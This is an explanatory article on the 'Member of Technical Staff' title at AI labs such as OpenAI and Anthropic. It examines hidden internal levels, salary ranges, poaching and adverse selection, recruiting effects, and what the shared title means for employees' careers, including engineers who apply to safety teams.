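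These edits could distort the 50 percent figure if Revelio Labs calculated it from current profiles. The rise would look too small if people have since added the newly prestigious title to old jobs, which would inflate the 2023 count, and too large if they have replaced "Member of Technical Staff" with something clearer. New jobs also take time to appear, so Revelio uses a model to predict arrivals and departures that profiles don't yet show. These problems cast little doubt on the finding that former interns and former directors share the title.

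### Levels inside the labs

Wilkie-Rogers also told Dunham that Anthropic's employees still have internal levels and pay bands. He had heard this from people at the company, and Anthropic's own research also suggests it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. According to *The Missing Junior* (2026), Token Runner's article about the study, junior employees have fallen since early 2025 from 21 to 14 percent of technical departments and from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires.

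To calculate those shares, someone at Anthropic had to sort its technical staff into junior and more senior. The economists may have used years of experience rather than an official grade. But they also found a sharp fall in postings for juniors, so Anthropic apparently decides how senior a person it wants before it starts recruiting.

Some job adverts include a rank. Anthropic's advert for a *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* asks for at least eight years of machine learning research experience and offers a salary of $340,000 to $425,000. "Staff" marks seniority here, though the advert later calls the job research engineer, and the person hired may well have the title Member of Technical Staff. OpenAI's advert for an *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement* has no rank in its title, but the text describes a "senior applied scientist". The research group Epoch AI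 cautions that job postings show the roles a company wants to fill, not its current staff.

Pay also varies widely under the title. Employers that sponsor foreign workers for an H-1B visa report a salary to the US Department of Labor. In filings that Business Insider examined in 2025, a Member of Technical Staff could earn $300,000 to $405,000 at Anthropic and $210,000 to $530,000 at OpenAI, according to the outlet's later article *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. OpenAI's top figure is two and a half times its lowest, so something other than the title determines pay. Internal levels are the most likely explanation, but individual bargaining or a shortage of certain skills could produce the same spread. The filings cover only staff on that visa and leave out equity, which may be worth far more than the differences in salary.

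### Ranks that colleagues can't see

Some people who like the shared title accept that levels exist but prefer not to see them. One is a former OpenAI employee who, as molochinations, wrote *Whither Titlelage?*, an essay on when companies should make titles visible. The writer had founded a small nonprofit that made health software, and meant it to have no visible titles. The payroll system prompted for each employee's title, and the writer filled them in without realising that all the staff would see them. Several employees then wanted to discuss "getting to the next level", and the writer took a few months to work out why.

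The writer argues that visible titles give people one more scarce thing to compete for. People also expect their titles only to improve, so companies keep adding grander ones. Microsoft created "Distinguished Engineer" about 25 years into its history, and Bell Labs' "Distinguished Member" of the technical staff may have had a similar origin.

The essay also gives an example of what companies lose without visible ranks. An engineer left Microsoft for Facebook's Seattle office when the office had only about a dozen engineers, and went back within three months because nobody answered the ideas he emailed. At Microsoft, where he was a "Principal Architect", he had always got a reply. The writer first concluded that the ideas probably weren't very good, but later decided that this explanation was too simple. People in a large company can't study every proposal they receive from strangers, and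 a title is a quick, crude guide to which ones deserve attention. Employees also use titles to work out whom to ask for help with a particular kind of work.

This is why molochinations thinks growing companies often bring visible titles back. But OpenAI kept its single title as it grew well into the thousands of engineers, and Meta, which called everyone in engineering a "Software Engineer", did so into the tens of thousands. Staff who can't see formal ranks probably rely more on reputation and personal connections, which newcomers will find harder to interpret than a title.

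### Hiding good employees from rivals

A more cynical explanation for the title is that it makes staff harder to poach. In *Anthropic's Member of Technical Staff (MTS) Title Explained*, Lasn, a technology executive who blogs about the industry, guesses that rivals searching LinkedIn can't easily pick out people with the experience they want. Wilkie-Rogers also told Dunham that competition for talent could be a factor.

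Waldman's *Job Assignments, Signalling, and Efficiency* (1984) analyses a model in which only a worker's current employer learns how able the worker is. Other firms have to infer it from the worker's assigned job, as Jin explains in a later paper on promotions. Everyone starts in the same low-level job, and the employer later decides whom to promote. Rivals see the promotion, conclude that the worker is good, and offer more money, so the employer has to raise the worker's pay to match.

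Promotion is therefore expensive, and an employer may avoid it even when the worker would be more useful in the higher job. Suppose a promoted engineer would produce an extra $50,000 a year, but rivals who noticed the promotion would bid $80,000 more. The employer does better by not promoting the engineer. Waldman found that such misplacement is frequent in his model, and that wages follow jobs more closely than ability. The problem tends to be less severe when workers have more skills that are useful only at their current firm, because those skills make a promotion more productive without raising rivals' bids.

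With a hidden level, a lab could promote the engineer without alerting outsiders, which might save it money. For example, two employees might have the same title, with one worth $300,000 a year to any lab and the other $700,000. If rivals could tell them apart, they would bid up to $700,000 for the stronger one, and the current lab would have to pay about that much to keep that employee.

If the two employees look alike to a rival lab, it expects $500,000 of work on average and might start with a bid near that. But their current lab knows which one is stronger. It would match the bid for that employee and let the other go, leaving the rival to pay about $500,000 for someone worth $300,000. A rival that foresees this won't bid much above $300,000, so the current lab can keep its stronger employee for little more than that. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

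Rivals do somewhat better if some strong employees leave for reasons other than money, such as a disagreement with management. Suppose the weaker employee always accepts an outside offer and the stronger one leaves a quarter of the time, whatever the lab pays. The average recruit is then worth $380,000, so rivals can afford to bid up to that amount.

Hiding ranks hurts stronger employees most, so they have good reason to let rivals know about their work. Many people at AI labs can do so easily. Research papers name their authors, public code usually records who wrote it, and people who move between labs remember which colleagues were good. Rivals could discover Alec Radford, for example, without knowing his job title. Employees can also tell recruiters their level and salary. The title probably conceals more about people who are early in their careers or whose work stays inside the company,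 such as the engineers who keep training runs going.

Neither Lasn nor Wilkie-Rogers offers evidence that a lab adopted the title to prevent poaching, and Brockman and McGrew gave other reasons for OpenAI's choice. Preventing poaching also seems an unlikely motive for OpenAI's founders, who were starting a small lab and had to recruit from much larger ones, but it could be a reason to keep the title now.

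### Recruits and applicants

Some people who already held top jobs have taken the title. Peter Bailis, a former Google vice president, had been Workday's chief technology officer for less than a year when Anthropic hired him to work on reinforcement learning engineering, according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram and was its chief technology officer, joined Anthropic as chief product officer and became a member of technical staff in its Labs group in 2026.

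On an ordinary career ladder, an executive who wants to do technical work again may have to accept a title that looks like a demotion. "Member of Technical Staff" avoids this because it doesn't show whether, or how far, the person has moved down. Anthropic does give some leaders titles with a clear rank, as it did in Krieger's earlier post. Both men could have come for the work or the equity, so these two moves don't establish that the title attracted anyone. Their arrival probably adds to the title's prestige more than the title helped them.

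A less wealthy company might lose a way to recruit engineers if it copied the single title. Start-ups that can't match other employers' salaries often offer grand titles instead, as molochinations points out, and an engineer may accept the title "VP of Engineering" at a company of four people. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay enough that they don't need to do this.

Ordinary applicants may also react differently from famous ones. The closest evidence comes from *The effect of flatter hierarchy on applicant pool gender diversity* (Hurst, Lee and Frake, 2024), which reports a field experiment with a US healthcare start-up that was hiring. Featuring a flatter hierarchy (fewer layers of management) in the recruiting materials had no significant effect on the number of applicants.

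Promoting a flatter hierarchy significantly reduced women's share of applicants in two experiments, while men's interest stayed the same or rose slightly, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why women are avoiding jobs at flat workplaces*. The study involved more than 8,000 job seekers, according to *Research* (2024), a summary by its three researchers for Harvard Business Review. Compared with men, women expected a flatter company to offer less chance of advancement, give them more work and be harder to fit into, according to PR Newswire's *Research Indicates Companies Touting Flatter Hierarchies Disproportionately Deter Women Job Applicants*. Michigan Ross' *Q&A with Professor Justin Frake* links the effect to worries about informal advancement and limited transparency.

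A flat hierarchy is different from a shared title. Bell Labs had six ranks above its Members of the Technical Staff, and a company with hardly any managers could still give every engineer a different grade. The worry about informal advancement still seems relevant, because applicants who can't see a career ladder may suspect that promotion depends on whom they know. But the experiments didn't test a shared title, and many applicants to OpenAI and Anthropic see a job advert whose title names an ordinary function. A lab could test the effect by describing its levels and promotion criteria to a random half of potential applicants and comparing who applies from each half.

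### Promotion and the next job

The shared title should make it easier to start at a lab without a doctorate and to move to a different kind of work later, unless the lab still has separate career ladders for research and engineering.

Experience may now be a bigger barrier than education. Anthropic requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience for its Staff Research Engineer post, but it also wants those eight years of research. Wilmers and colleagues found that its hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation, and new graduates have had little chance to show either. Token Runner reports that the company tripled in size while the junior share fell. If all the staffing figures cover the same period, the number of junior technical employees still grew by about 80 percent. Former interns can hold the title, but that doesn't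 mean the company hires many beginners.

The shared title harms employees most by hiding their promotions. Someone who rises three levels in four years has the same title on their CV throughout, while a counterpart at Oracle could show a series of promotions. Outside employers then have to judge the person partly by the average reputation of everyone at the lab with that title. This helps people who are weaker or less experienced than the average and harms those who are better. The effect is larger for people whose best work is confidential than for those with well-known papers.

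Employees can make up for much of this by describing the size of their projects, the decisions they made and the people they led. They could also add their internal level, though an outsider may not know what it means. Bloom and colleagues found that people edited past jobs on their profiles steadily more often in the six months before a change of employer, reaching about twice the rate of a year earlier. The title can also cause trouble while someone is still in the job, because an outside supplier or partner can't tell from it whether the person is allowed to make a decision.

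### Engineers applying to safety teams

OpenAI had 749 open vacancies on 21 August 2026, according to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an unofficial tracker of job adverts. The oldest, "Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training", had been open for 3.2 years, and "Researcher, Alignment" had been open for two. FirstIn suggests that a post stays open this long because the hiring standard is high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts the job. It seems at least as likely that OpenAI hires many people through the same standing advert, particularly as half of the ten longest-running vacancies were for software engineers.

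OpenAI accepts engineers for some of its "Researcher" posts, while Anthropic advises them to apply as engineers. At either company, an applicant who hopes to move into research may want to ask how often engineers on that team choose their own research questions and who would assess that work. They may also want to ask what level the offer is for, because a low starting level, which outsiders won't see, could affect pay for years.

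Moving to another employer can be harder. A university, a government institute or a small safety organisation may still hire scientists and engineers separately, and it can't tell from the title "Member of Technical Staff" which the applicant has been. A safety engineer who built the tests for an unreleased model may have no paper to point to, while a colleague with the same title has several. Anyone in that position would benefit from asking for authorship, or at least a written statement of their contribution, while the people who can confirm it still work with them.
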